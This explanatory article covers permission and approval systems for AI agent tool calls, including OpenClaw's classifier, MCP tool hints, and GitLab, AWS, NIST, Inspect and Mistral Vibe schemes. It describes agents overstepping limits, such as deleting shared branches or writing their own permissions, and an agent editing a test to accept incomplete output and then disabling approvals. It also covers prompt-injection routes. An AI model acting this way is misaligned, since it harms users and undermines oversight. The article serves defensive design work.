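# Approval Classes for AI Agent Tools: Read-Only, Mutating, Exec-Capable and Control-Plane Permissions

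## How an agent's tool calls are permitted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading and editing files, searching the web, running programs or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named operation. The program around the model, called the harness, then carries out the request or declines it. Because some operations are harmless and others can destroy a week's work, the harness needs a way to decide which calls to run immediately, which should wait for a person's approval and which to refuse.

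One way to permit an agent's tool calls is to sort them into approval classes. The calls in a class share one permission rule because they can have the same kind of effect. Read-only calls retrieve information and change nothing. Mutating calls create, change, send or delete something through a fixed operation, such as editing a file. Exec-capable calls can run arbitrary commands or code, so they can have the effects of any other class. Control-plane calls act on the agent system's own sessions, sub-agents, schedule, settings or permissions.

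### The loop and the check

A model receives a short description of each tool, giving the tool's name, what it does and the inputs it takes. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, prints some of the descriptions that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends to its model. The shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, and a weather tool that a user has added takes a latitude and a longitude. The model never receives the code behind these descriptions and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own".

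The agent then works in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the model replies with a tool call or a final answer. If it makes a call, the harness runs the operation, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. Bolin notes that one request can set off hundreds of calls, and few people would want to inspect them one at a time.

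The term "harness" is new and has no settled meaning. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the software layer between the model and its environment. This definition excludes the model's weights and training data, as well as the things the agent works on, such as the code it edits. The permission check is part of this layer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can write "never push to the main branch" into the standing instructions, and the model will probably comply. But Anthropic warns that such instructions only shape what the model tries to do. The program enforces the permission rules regardless of what the model tries.

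The check has three possible outcomes, which the coding harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) labels allow, ask and deny. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness designed to be built into other programs, treats the check as a function with the same three outcomes. The outcome depends on the tool, the inputs to the call, the state of the running system and the permission policy in force. The same editing tool may therefore warrant one outcome for a file inside the project and another for a file in the user's home folder.

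Approval classes split the decision whether to permit a tool call into two steps, either of which can be wrong while the other is right. The harness first sorts the call into a class, mostly from the tool's name and inputs, and then looks up the rule for that class.

### Six calls in one session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date that prints wrongly on invoices, and to make sure the tests still pass.

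The agent first asks to read the file that formats the invoice. Under usual settings, this read-only call runs at once, because both Claude Code and Codex read files in the project folder without asking. Read-only calls can still do harm. On Windows, just looking up a file on a network share can send the user's credentials to the computer that hosts it, so Anthropic has a separate check for reads from network paths.

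Next the agent searches the web for the behaviour of a date library, which again only retrieves information, but from strangers. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 summary of a workshop that the US standards agency held on agent tools, sorts agent systems by whether they can write and whether they work in a trusted environment. Under that scheme, searching company documents and searching the open web are both read-only but are classified separately. OpenAI's Codex searches a stored index of pages by default instead of the live web, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. A search may also run on the model provider's servers, in which case the developer's own program usually sees it only after it has happened. The program has to decide whether to permit such searches earlier, when it offers the search tool to the model.

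The agent now edits the invoice file, which is a mutating call. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness first prompts the person for approval, and an approval that covers further edits lasts only until the session ends. Codex in its standard preset makes the same edit without approval, provided the file is inside the project. Some harnesses run mechanical checks before applying the permission rule. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* rejects any path that leads outside the project and refuses to overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session.

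Then the agent asks to run the tests with the command `npm test`. The command looks as modest as the edit did. But `npm test` starts whatever script the project has listed under that name, and the script runs the project's code, including the lines the agent has just written. The harness cannot know from the command what will happen, which is why the call counts as exec-capable. (Harnesses often make exceptions for commands they recognise. Claude Code runs `ls` and `grep`, for example, as read-only.)

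In Manual mode, the developer now sees an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one call before it runs. Anthropic's example of this prompt uses the same command. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and up to four answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and hand further approvals to an automatic reviewer; or no.

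A plain "yes" to a permission prompt approves one call, while choosing not to be asked again creates a standing rule that decides future calls in advance. Standing rules can allow a call, forbid it or require the agent to ask first. An allow list names the tools or command patterns that run without asking. When several rules match one call, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule denying every `aws` command therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if a narrower rule allows it.

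The tests fail in two places, and the agent asks to start a sub-agent, a second run of the model with its own instructions, to investigate one of the failures. This is a control-plane call because it creates another actor whose calls the harness must also judge, even though the call itself changes no file and runs no command. The sub-agent's calls are harder to judge because the main agent's instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so anything the main agent delegates appears to have the user's authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for checking the task when the agent hands it over, while the harness can still identify it as the agent's choice rather than the user's.

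The last call is an edit to a settings file. To stop the interruptions, the agent proposes adding `npm test` and a few other commands to the allow list. This is the same operation as the edit to the invoice, but this file controls what the agent can do without asking. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, the program saves that rule in a settings file inside the project folder, so an agent free to edit that file could write its own permissions. Harnesses therefore treat such locations separately. Codex keeps its own settings folder read-only even when the rest of the project is open to edits. In nearly every mode, Claude Code excludes writes to protected paths from automatic approval.

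Gertler and colleagues describe how a lapse here could lead an agent to edit a test to accept incomplete output, then give a new tool write access, and finally switch off the approval that governed the tool. No single step looks like a loss of control. This seems to be the best argument for a control-plane class, since a change to permissions affects how every later call is decided, whereas a mutating call takes effect only once.

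### Who answers, and what a refusal does

An approval request does not have to go to a person. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, distinguish systems that enforce a policy with fixed rules, systems that use a second AI model to judge compliance, and systems that ask the user to decide. Commercial products combine these approaches. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default but can send eligible ones to a reviewing agent instead. Claude Code's automatic reviewer reads the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a call. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that this kind of review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

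Refusing a call does not always end the agent's work. If the developer answers "no" and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason, and the agent continues. A "no" without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. When the automatic reviewer blocks a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result, with an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and asks the human. If no human is available, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that sorts calls into classes much like these four, denies the call by default.

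### What the sandbox adds

A permission check determines whether a call runs, but it doesn't control what the call does once it starts. If the developer approves `npm test` and the script uploads the customer database, the check won't stop the upload.

The control for that case is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and networks a running command can reach. By default, Codex on a user's own machine runs commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and allows writing only in the project folder. The upload would fail unless the developer had also approved network access for the command.

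Gertler and colleagues argue that a description of an agent should list permissions and sandbox separately because they fail separately. A command can stay inside its sandbox and still delete everything in the project, which is a failure of permission. Once a process has escaped its sandbox, no approval rule can contain it. Permissions and sandbox can also cover different tools. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools the user plugs in from outside must supply their own safeguards. A harness can refuse to call such a tool, but it does not confine the tool once it runs.

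In practice, a sandbox often takes the place of approval prompts. With Claude Code's sandbox on, shell commands inside it run without a prompt by default, although a specific rule such as "ask before `git push`" still applies. Codex's standard preset similarly runs commands within the project without asking, but asks when one needs network access. The right approval rule for an exec-capable call therefore depends a good deal on the sandbox around it.

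### Why a call may be unwanted

The invoice session involved no bad intent. Michael and Roesner surveyed permission system designs, and most of those that name an adversary assume an agent that means well but can make mistakes or be tricked. There are three main ways such an agent can propose a call its user would not want.

An agent may misjudge the effect of a tool call. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a resource other people are using for a test copy. In the invoice session, the tests might clear a database that the agent believes is disposable.

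An agent may understand what a tool call will do and still go beyond its task. This overreach is hard to spot because the reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

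Or an attacker may have redirected the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The web search in the invoice session is the obvious place for such instructions to enter. The search itself is harmless, but the instructions could lead to a later call that does damage, perhaps a shell command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

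Anthropic lists a fourth possibility, a model with a goal of its own, but wrote in the same post that it did not then see this in practice. The defence in every case is to block the call. This suits approval classes, because a class depends on what a call can do and not on why the agent proposed it. It is also their main limitation, because deleting a branch the user wanted gone and deleting one the user needed are the same operation in the same class, and can be distinguished only by the user's request.

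### Where a decision can go wrong

Approval rules depend on each tool call being in the right class. Codex always asks for approval before it calls an outside tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This is a sensible way to resolve contradictory labels, but it relies on the tool's developer having declared the danger. A tool that deletes records but is labelled only as read-only is in the wrong class, and a strict rule for destructive tools will not catch it.

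Claude Code in Manual mode and Codex in its standard preset would both classify the invoice edit as a file change, but their rules for that class differ. Claude Code asks the developer before making the edit, and Codex does not. Better classification would not resolve this difference. It depends on how much harm an unwanted edit does, given that the developer can usually undo it through version control, and how disruptive an interruption is.

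Even when a tool is in the right class and asking for approval is the right rule, the developer may still approve something harmful. The prompt for running the tests shows a description and a two-word command. It does not show the script that the command will start, or whether the agent rewrote that script a minute earlier.

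## How OpenClaw assigns approval classes

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Peter Steinberger built it, and a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now develops it. It has about 359,000 stars on GitHub. Its source code includes a short function that sorts each tool call into one of eight approval classes and determines whether the call can run without approval. This section describes the function as of April 2026.

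OpenClaw's documentation gives the classifier's rules as the permission model for a small test client. The client tests the connection that code editors and agents use to exchange messages in a shared format, the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), without requiring an editor. Commands that OpenClaw runs on a user's machine in ordinary use go through separate controls.

### Finding the tool's name

The classifier first identifies the tool being called. The tool's name can appear in the call's metadata, in its raw input (the arguments for the tool) or in its title, where the classifier takes the text before the first colon, as in `exec: uname -a`. It converts each name to lower case and accepts only names of up to 128 characters, made up of letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. It returns the class `unknown` and stops if two places contain different names, if the metadata or raw input contains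 a malformed name, or if it finds no name.

The classifier is more lenient with titles. The Agent Client Protocol defines a title as a human-readable description of what the tool is doing, such as "Reading configuration file". The spaces in such a title break the format rule, so the classifier ignores it and relies on the metadata and raw input. In OpenClaw's tests (2026), a call with the title "Searching files" runs without a prompt because its raw input contains the tool name `search`.

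The protocol also has a field in which the agent can declare what kind of call it is making, such as read, edit, delete or execute. These kinds are similar to approval classes, but the classifier ignores the field. One test declares the call `thread: reply` to be a read and confirms that the client still asks for approval. OpenClaw decides what the tool's name implies, although the agent supplies that name.

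### From name to class

Once it has a name, the classifier runs a fixed series of tests and stops at the first match.

The classifier first checks whether the tool is `read`. If it is, the classifier looks for a file path in the raw input and then in the title, expands shorthand such as `~` for the home folder, and checks whether the path leads inside the working directory. The path `docs/security.md` passes. If the path leads outside it, or the call has no path, the classifier assigns the class `other` and skips the remaining tests.

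The classifier then checks for three search tools. For both reads and searches, it also requires a tool name that OpenClaw recognises as trusted. A tool named `fs_read` therefore does not qualify as a read just because its name sounds like one.

The next group is owner-only tools. Other people can message an OpenClaw assistant, for example in a group chat, but only the owner can use these tools. According to *Tool security*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, the program removes `whatsapp_login`, `cron` and `gateway` from the available tools when anyone else sends the message. The classifier looks up the class of an owner-only tool in OpenClaw's general tool policy.

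If the tool isn't owner-only, the classifier compares its name with a list of exec-capable tools and then a list of control-plane tools. A separate function then uses the name and input to determine whether the call would change something. The classifier assigns `other` to any call still without a class.

| Class | What belongs in it | Tool names written into the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| `unknown` | Calls with missing, malformed or conflicting names | None |
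| `readonly_scoped` | Reads inside the working directory | `read` |
| `readonly_search` | Searches | `search`, `web_search`, `memory_search` |
| `interactive` | Some owner-only tools | None; the general tool policy supplies them |
| `exec_capable` | Tools that can run commands or code | `exec`, `spawn`, `shell`, `bash`, `process`, `code_execution` |
| `control_plane` | Tools that manage the agent and its sessions | `sessions_spawn`, `sessions_send`, `session_status` |
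| `mutating` | Other calls that change something | None; a separate function decides |
| `other` | Everything else, including reads outside the working directory | None |

The general tool policy can also put an owner-only tool in a class that has its own list. For example, `gateway` is control-plane in OpenClaw's tests, although it isn't on the classifier's control-plane list. `cron`, `nodes` and `whatsapp_login` are also owner-only in the tests. Of these, `whatsapp_login` is the most likely to be in the `interactive` class, since a person has to complete the login.

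### The invoice session in OpenClaw's classes

Suppose the agent fixing the invoice dates makes its six calls through this client, using OpenClaw's tools. The table lists those calls and two more: an attempt to read a private login key outside the project, and a call whose title names `exec` while its raw input names `search`.

| Call | Tool name | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice file | `read` | `readonly_scoped` | Run |
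| Search the web for the date library | `web_search` | `readonly_search` | Run |
| Edit the invoice file | `edit` | `mutating` | Ask |
| Run `npm test` | `exec` | `exec_capable` | Ask |
| Start a sub-agent | `sessions_spawn` | `control_plane` | Ask |
| Add commands to the allow list in a settings file | `edit` | `mutating` | Ask |
| Read the private key `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | `read` | `other` | Ask |
| Call with conflicting names | None | `unknown` | Ask |

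The settings edit gets the same label as the invoice edit, even though it changes the agent's own permissions. This is because the classifier checks the path of a read but not the path of an edit. Its control-plane class covers tools built to manage the agent, but misses an ordinary editing tool used on the agent's settings. This does no harm in this client, which asks about both edits, but the labels would be a poor basis for a rule such as "allow mutating calls and ask about control-plane ones".

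### Eight classes and two outcomes

Only `readonly_scoped` and `readonly_search` calls run automatically. Calls in the other six classes all trigger the same approval request, and the classifier never refuses a call. The approval prompt receives the tool's name and the call's title but not the class, so a developer who sees `gateway: reload` has to know already that `gateway` manages the assistant itself.

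Within this client, replacing the eight labels with "run" and "ask" would make no difference to users. Only four tool names can ever lead to automatic approval: `read`, `search`, `web_search` and `memory_search`. The classes sit on top of this allow list, which the documentation accurately describes as the basis for automatic approval in the client.

The function does return the class along with the decision, so other parts of the program could use it. OpenClaw's documentation, however, explains permissions in other terms. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* gives five modes for commands on the user's machine:

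- `deny` blocks all commands.
- `allowlist` runs the commands on a list and silently refuses the rest.
- `ask` runs listed commands and asks a person about the others.
- `auto` sends eligible unlisted commands to an automatic reviewer, which can allow them, deny them or ask a person.
- `full` runs commands without the ordinary prompts.

ACPX, a separate command-line client, can be set to approve only reads, approve all requests or deny all requests. The reads-only setting is closest to the classifier's division.

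These modes can give a very different result from the classifier, so judging OpenClaw by the classifier alone would overestimate how cautious it is. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists `full`, with prompts off, as the default for commands that run directly on the user's machine. The test client always asks for approval before running `npm test`, but an ordinary OpenClaw session with default settings runs it without asking.

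The distinctions behind the classes also appear elsewhere in OpenClaw. In a read-only session, OpenClaw removes the `edit`, `write` and `apply_patch` tools and denies shell commands.

OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* also has a section on control-plane tools, which singles out `gateway` and `cron`. `gateway` can expose secrets in the configuration and update the installed program, and `cron` creates scheduled jobs that continue after the conversation ends. The section advises operators to deny both tools, along with `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send`, for any agent that handles untrusted content. Although this rule applies to a class of tools, operators have to list all four by name.

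### Why the order matters

OpenClaw prompts for approval when a call matches any of its tests for owner-only, exec-capable, control-plane or mutating calls. Changing the order of these tests would change some calls' labels, but not whether the calls run.

The position of the read and search tests matters more, because they come first and are the only ones that can let a call run without approval. This is safe as long as no tool is on both a safe list and a dangerous one, and currently none is. But if a programmer added `exec` to the search list by mistake, commands would run without approval, because the classifier would never reach the exec-capable test. Putting the strict tests first would prevent this.

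The main effect of this order is that a call's label usually depends more on the tool's name than on what the call does. For example, the `process` tool manages running commands, and one of its actions only lists them. The exec-capable test comes before the mutation test and considers only the name, so the client asks for approval even for `process: list`. OpenClaw's test suite confirms this result for `process: list`, `gateway: status`, `cron: status` and `nodes: list`.

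This also explains why `session_status` counts as control-plane, although it sounds like a simple query. The tool can change which model a session uses. *fix: preserve bootstrap paths and expose failed mutations* (Swader and gumadeiras), a change to OpenClaw's error reporting, counts such a switch as a mutating call. If the classifier tested for mutation first, it would label a model switch `mutating` and a plain query `control_plane`, even though the switch arguably fits `control_plane` better. Because the control-plane test comes first, both are labeled `control_plane`.

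That label suits a change of model, which affects everything the agent does afterwards, but it is too strict for a query. OpenClaw's own advice is less strict about the tool. `session_status` is not among the four tools it recommends denying around untrusted content, and a sample configuration for a public-facing agent allows `session_status` while denying `gateway` and `cron`. It would be cleaner to have one tool for checking the session and another for changing it, because the name alone would then be enough to classify the call correctly.

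### What failing closed costs

The classifier fails closed in several places, meaning that it withholds permission when it cannot identify a call. Each of these produces prompts for calls that are probably harmless. The client asks before fetching an ordinary web page with `fetch`, before any read by a tool that OpenClaw does not recognise, and before a `read` call that gives no path. It also asks about a call titled "Reading configuration file", the protocol's own example of a title, if neither the metadata nor the raw input names the tool.

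One-word titles can also cause an approval prompt. "Searching" is a valid tool name, so it conflicts with `search` in the raw input, and the call becomes `unknown`. "Searching files" causes no conflict because the space makes it invalid as a tool name.

OpenClaw's developers seem to have run into this problem when they introduced the rule about conflicting names. *ACP: fail closed on conflicting tool identity hints*, which introduced the rule, also restored the use of raw input to identify safe tools and added a test for it, according to its notes. An earlier draft presumably asked for approval for ordinary searches.

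The number of extra prompts depends mostly on the connected agent. An agent that uses OpenClaw's tool names will cause few, while one that names all its tools differently could trigger a prompt on nearly every read. Frequent prompts are tolerable in a test client, because the developer is at the keyboard and wants to see what the connection is doing, but they would be much harder to accept in a long working session.

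In return, a new tool still needs approval if somebody forgets to classify it. OpenClaw's agents now request most settings changes through a tool named `openclaw`, and `gateway` can no longer write them. The April classifier would require approval for `openclaw` even if nobody had added it to a list, because it is not one of the four names that can run automatically.

This client normally turns the developer's answer into "allow once" or "reject once". If the agent offers only permanent options, the client uses those instead, so a "no" to `gateway: reload` becomes "always reject" even if the developer meant to refuse only once.

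### Tying an approval to one action

When OpenClaw asks for approval to run a command on the user's machine, it waits up to 30 minutes for an answer by default. In that time, the agent or another program could change the script that the command will run, so the command could do something the developer didn't approve.

OpenClaw records what the developer is approving and checks it again before the command starts. The record includes the exact command with its arguments, the working directory and the environment (the named settings a program inherits when it starts). All of these can change what a command does. For instance, `bash run-tests.sh` runs a different file if the working directory changes.

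The record also covers the program the command will start. An operating system usually finds a program by searching a list of folders in order, so a new file with the same name in an earlier folder can run instead. OpenClaw therefore records the program's actual location. If the program's file is writable, OpenClaw also stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents change. When the command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to take a similar snapshot of the script file. If any of these differ at launch, OpenClaw denies the command.

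Before OpenClaw asks for approval to run a command on another device, it prepares a complete plan, which it then stores with the approval. According to the documentation for the June 2026 release, it does this because there is a delay between the request and the answer. The approval does not cover later edits to the command. In the June release, OpenClaw rejected the run if the command or directory changed after the request. The current version discards the change and runs the stored plan, but it still rejects a changed environment.

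OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges a limit to file checking. A script can load other files, and OpenClaw does not try to trace them all. It looks for exactly one local file to check, and if it cannot identify one, it refuses to run the command even with approval. The documentation gives package scripts as an example. If the agent in the invoice session needed approval for `npm test`, which runs a package script, OpenClaw would deny the command even after the developer approved it.

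Refusing one-off approvals for these commands is inconvenient but defensible, since the developer would be approving a script that the prompt does not show. OpenClaw instead recommends a sandbox, a separate machine or a deliberate standing permission. However, a standing permission covers whatever the script contains each time it runs, so refusing one-off approvals may lead some developers to use a weaker check.

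If a developer chooses "always allow" for a command, OpenClaw permits that command only with the same arguments and in the same directory. Rules saved this way before version 2026.8.1 did not include the directory, and they stop working after an upgrade. For a scheduled job, the permission also depends on the agent, the job's definition and the environment, and changing even one byte of the command brings back the approval prompt.

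OpenClaw allows broader permanent approvals for some external tools than for shell commands. When it hosts a Codex session, the user can permanently allow a tool on a server they have connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for adding tools to agents. That permission covers one agent, one server and one tool, with any arguments. Choosing "always allow" for a tool named `publish_page` therefore lets the agent publish any page, whereas choosing it for a shell command permits only that exact command in one directory.

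## How other systems divide tools and ask for approval

OpenClaw's classifier relies mainly on a tool's name to determine what a call could do. Other systems sort tools by other properties, such as whether they can destroy data, interact with outsiders or change permissions. Two schemes can therefore describe the same tool accurately but lead to different decisions about whether a person should approve it.

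### Hints from the tool's author

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the harness that connects to it. Anyone can write a server, and since March 2025 authors have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The MCP reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* defines each hint and the value a client should assume if the author leaves it out.

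| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside parties | True |

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision changed a great deal, including how clients and servers connect, but its *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints.

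A tool can have any combination of these properties. The destructive and idempotent hints matter mainly for tools that change something, so there are ten useful combinations, two for read-only tools and eight for all others. The protocol doesn't assign permission rules to these combinations. The project's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), suggests that a client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before a destructive one and retry an idempotent one after a failure.

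Clients can use the open-world hint after a call as well as before it, because it indicates that the tool's output may contain text written by strangers. OpenClaw puts `web_search` and `memory_search` in the same class, but the hint would distinguish them, because searching the web is open-world and searching the agent's own memory is not.

The defaults for missing hints are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool may destroy data and contact outsiders, so forgetting the hints leads to extra prompts rather than unapproved actions. In practice this protection is patchy, because many servers ship without hints and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

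Each hint applies to a whole tool, so a shell tool has the same hints whether a command lists files or deletes them. An interest group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic plans to discuss whether clients should instead evaluate some hints at call time.

Accurate hints on every tool can still fail to show the danger of using tools together. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and send information out, because prompt injection can then make the agent send out the private data. The Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstration that needed only a malicious event description in Google Calendar, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Approval classes have the same weakness if the harness evaluates each call separately. Searching a mailbox is read-only, but its danger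 depends on the other tools in the session. A harness could compensate by recording that a session has read untrusted content and then asking for approval before any call that could send data out.

### Read, write, delete and permissions

GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, divides its agents' tools into three categories in *Agent tool governance*. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify resources, and delete tools remove them. By default, read tools run without a prompt, while write and delete tools need approval. The distinction between writing and deleting therefore doesn't affect approval until an administrator changes a setting.

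Administrators can set each tool individually to always allow, always ask or always deny, so GitLab's categories mostly supply the starting values. Denied tools are hidden from the agent, so it can't waste time requesting them.

GitLab's documentation for this feature, which is in beta, says in one place that a tool with no rule gets the default for its category, and in another that it gets "always allow". The second passage may refer to tools that nobody has categorised. If so, a new tool would run without approval, whereas a careful MCP client or OpenClaw's classifier would require it.

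Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, has a permission system that predates AI agents and makes a distinction GitLab lacks. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five levels for the actions in its services:

- List actions show that a resource exists but not what it contains.
- Read actions show its contents and attributes.
- Tagging actions change only the tags attached to it.
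- Write actions create, delete or modify resources.
- Permissions management actions control who has access.

The last level is a clear precedent for a control-plane class. In Amazon's file storage service, `PutObject`, which stores a file, is a write action, but `PutBucketPolicy`, which sets the access rules for a whole store of files, is a permissions management action. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that grants this level of access.

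AWS can separate the two because each has its own named action, while the settings edit in OpenClaw does not. A control-plane class is much easier to enforce if the agent can change its permissions only through dedicated operations.

AWS's permissions management level excludes network controls such as security groups, which act as firewalls for AWS machines. An action that opened a private server to the internet would therefore fall outside the level, although it too affects who can reach the data. AWS also lists some actions under two levels. For example, `DetachRolePolicy`, which removes a set of permissions from a role, is listed as both permissions management and write. An approval system that borrowed these levels would need a rule for such overlaps, and the obvious choice would be to apply the stricter level.

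NIST sorted tools more broadly. At the workshop behind its summary, about 140 experts proposed seven possible bases for a taxonomy, including function, access, the severity and reversibility of possible harm, how reliably a model can use the tool, and how easily someone can monitor its effects. NIST then set out a taxonomy by function, with 11 types of tool under perception, reasoning and action. Two of these types, "running code" and "agent interaction" (which includes sub-agents), roughly match the exec-capable class and part of the control-plane class. But NIST also puts file operations under running code, so editing an invoice and running an arbitrary script share a type. That grouping is acceptable for helping developers describe their agents, which was NIST's purpose, but it would make a poor permission rule.

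NIST's other taxonomy, which is based on write access and environment, also separates constrained from unrestricted write access. In an untrusted environment, an agent that works through a browser has constrained write access, while one that controls a whole computer has unrestricted write access.

### An email tool and a shell tool

To show the differences, the table applies each scheme's definitions to two tools that most people would consider risky, one that sends an email to any address and one that runs any shell command. Some placements are debatable because the definitions leave room for interpretation.

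| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Email tool | Shell tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval classes, as in OpenClaw | What a call can do | Mutating | Exec-capable |
| MCP hints | Four separate properties | Not read-only, arguably not destructive, not idempotent, open-world | Not read-only, destructive, not idempotent, open-world |
| GitLab | Whether the tool retrieves, changes or removes something | Write | Any of the three; delete is the cautious choice |
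| AWS | The kind of access to a resource | Write | Any of the five; permissions management is the cautious choice |
| NIST, by function | What the tool is for | Software extension or human interaction | Running code |
| NIST, by access | Write access and environment | Constrained write; environment varies | Write; environment varies |

Sending an email adds a message to someone's inbox and removes nothing. A tool's author could therefore accurately mark it as non-destructive, and a client that warned only about destructive tools would send a confidential file to the wrong person without asking for approval. GitLab's defaults would require approval for the same call, as they do for every write. Neither scheme has a category for actions that delete nothing but can't be undone, and GitLab mentions irreversibility only in connection with removing resources. Reversibility, one of the properties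 raised at the NIST workshop, seems more useful than destructiveness for email.

GitLab and AWS sort tools by effect, but a shell command can have any effect, so the only safe option is to put the shell tool in the most severe category. Running `ls` would then require approval under the same rule as deleting a database. Schemes that sort by capability can have a category for tools that run code, and a harness can apply a specific rule to that category, such as requiring a sandbox.

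MCP has no hint for running code. The accurate hints for a shell tool are also the defaults a client assumes for an unlabelled tool, so the client can't tell a shell tool from an unlabelled weather lookup by the hints alone. This is a good reason to have an exec-capable class, even in a system that already records whether tools are destructive.

### Who assigns the class

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool's author assigns the hints and may get them wrong or lie. The MCP specification, *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

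The warning came from a dispute over whether the hints had any value. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The specification left each client to decide how much weight to give the hints. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it and make no further distinction. This weakens the rule considerably, because these clients will trust a dishonest server's hints once it is installed.

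A client can safely use an untrusted hint if the hint can only make the client more cautious. Codex's rule for tools labelled destructive works this way. A tool falsely labelled destructive only causes an unnecessary prompt, whereas a client that skipped approval because of a false safety label could let the tool delete the user's files.

When the harness vendor assigns the class, as with OpenClaw's lists, dishonesty is less of a concern, but a mistake affects every user at once. The vendor also can't know much about tools that other people wrote. AWS has an easier job because it builds the services, labels their actions and enforces the permissions.

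GitLab lets the owner of a group of projects set rules for all of them, and a project's maintainer can make those rules stricter but not looser. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

An administrator's rules can have gaps that are hard to see. *Tool Approval* describes the approval system in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models. The person running a test writes patterns for tool names and, if necessary, for their inputs. Inspect rejects any call that no pattern covers. One example policy sends `bash` and `python` calls to a person and ends with a catch-all rule that automatically approves everything else, which saves listing every tool. Inspect treats `bash` as a prefix, so the policy also covers `bash_session`. But if someone later added a shell tool named `terminal`, it would match only the catch-all rule and run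 without human approval. Without that rule, Inspect would reject the call.

A rule may also cover less than it appears to. Inspect can run Codex in a mode where the model writes a script that calls other tools. The policy then applies to the call that starts the script, but not to the calls the script makes.

Vibe Code, Mistral's coding agent, can load settings from the project it is working on, including permissions for individual tools. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, Vibe loads these settings only after the user trusts the folder. The trust dialog lists the files it has found but doesn't analyse them. A developer who downloads a stranger's project and clicks "Trust folder" may therefore let that stranger decide which tool calls need approval.

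A model can also decide whether to approve a call. In Vibe's "smart approve" mode, the harness first applies any fixed rules and reuses approvals from the current session. A model then classifies each remaining call as safe or risky based on the user's request and the call's inputs. If the call is classified as safe, Vibe runs it immediately and shows a note explaining why. If it is classified as risky, Vibe holds it back and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer. Vibe asks the user if the agent keeps making risky calls, repeats the same one, or makes a call the model can't classify.

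Because the model takes the user's request into account, it can tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one, which an approval class alone cannot do. But if the model wrongly judges a call safe, the call runs with the user's full access. Mistral warns that smart approve is not a sandbox. For work with untrusted code or sensitive credentials, it recommends asking before every call or using an isolated environment.

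### Research proposals and five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner looked at research proposals and products. Between April and early June 2026, they collected 30 candidates by following citations from influential papers and existing surveys. They dropped nine that concerned language models without tools, gave individual users no say in the policy, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source system without a paper. The first author did most of the classification, with periodic feedback from the second.

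They recorded how users express a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces them. Twelve proposals tried to reduce the work for users, 11 gave their policies a formal basis, and 12 enforced them with predictable mechanisms instead of a model's judgement, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Being unable to do so is a serious problem with standing rules, because a permission that is reasonable for one task may be dangerous for the next.

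Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They used new accounts in clean environments and granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They gave each agent tasks under every available permission setting, then revoked access and checked whether the agent still had it.

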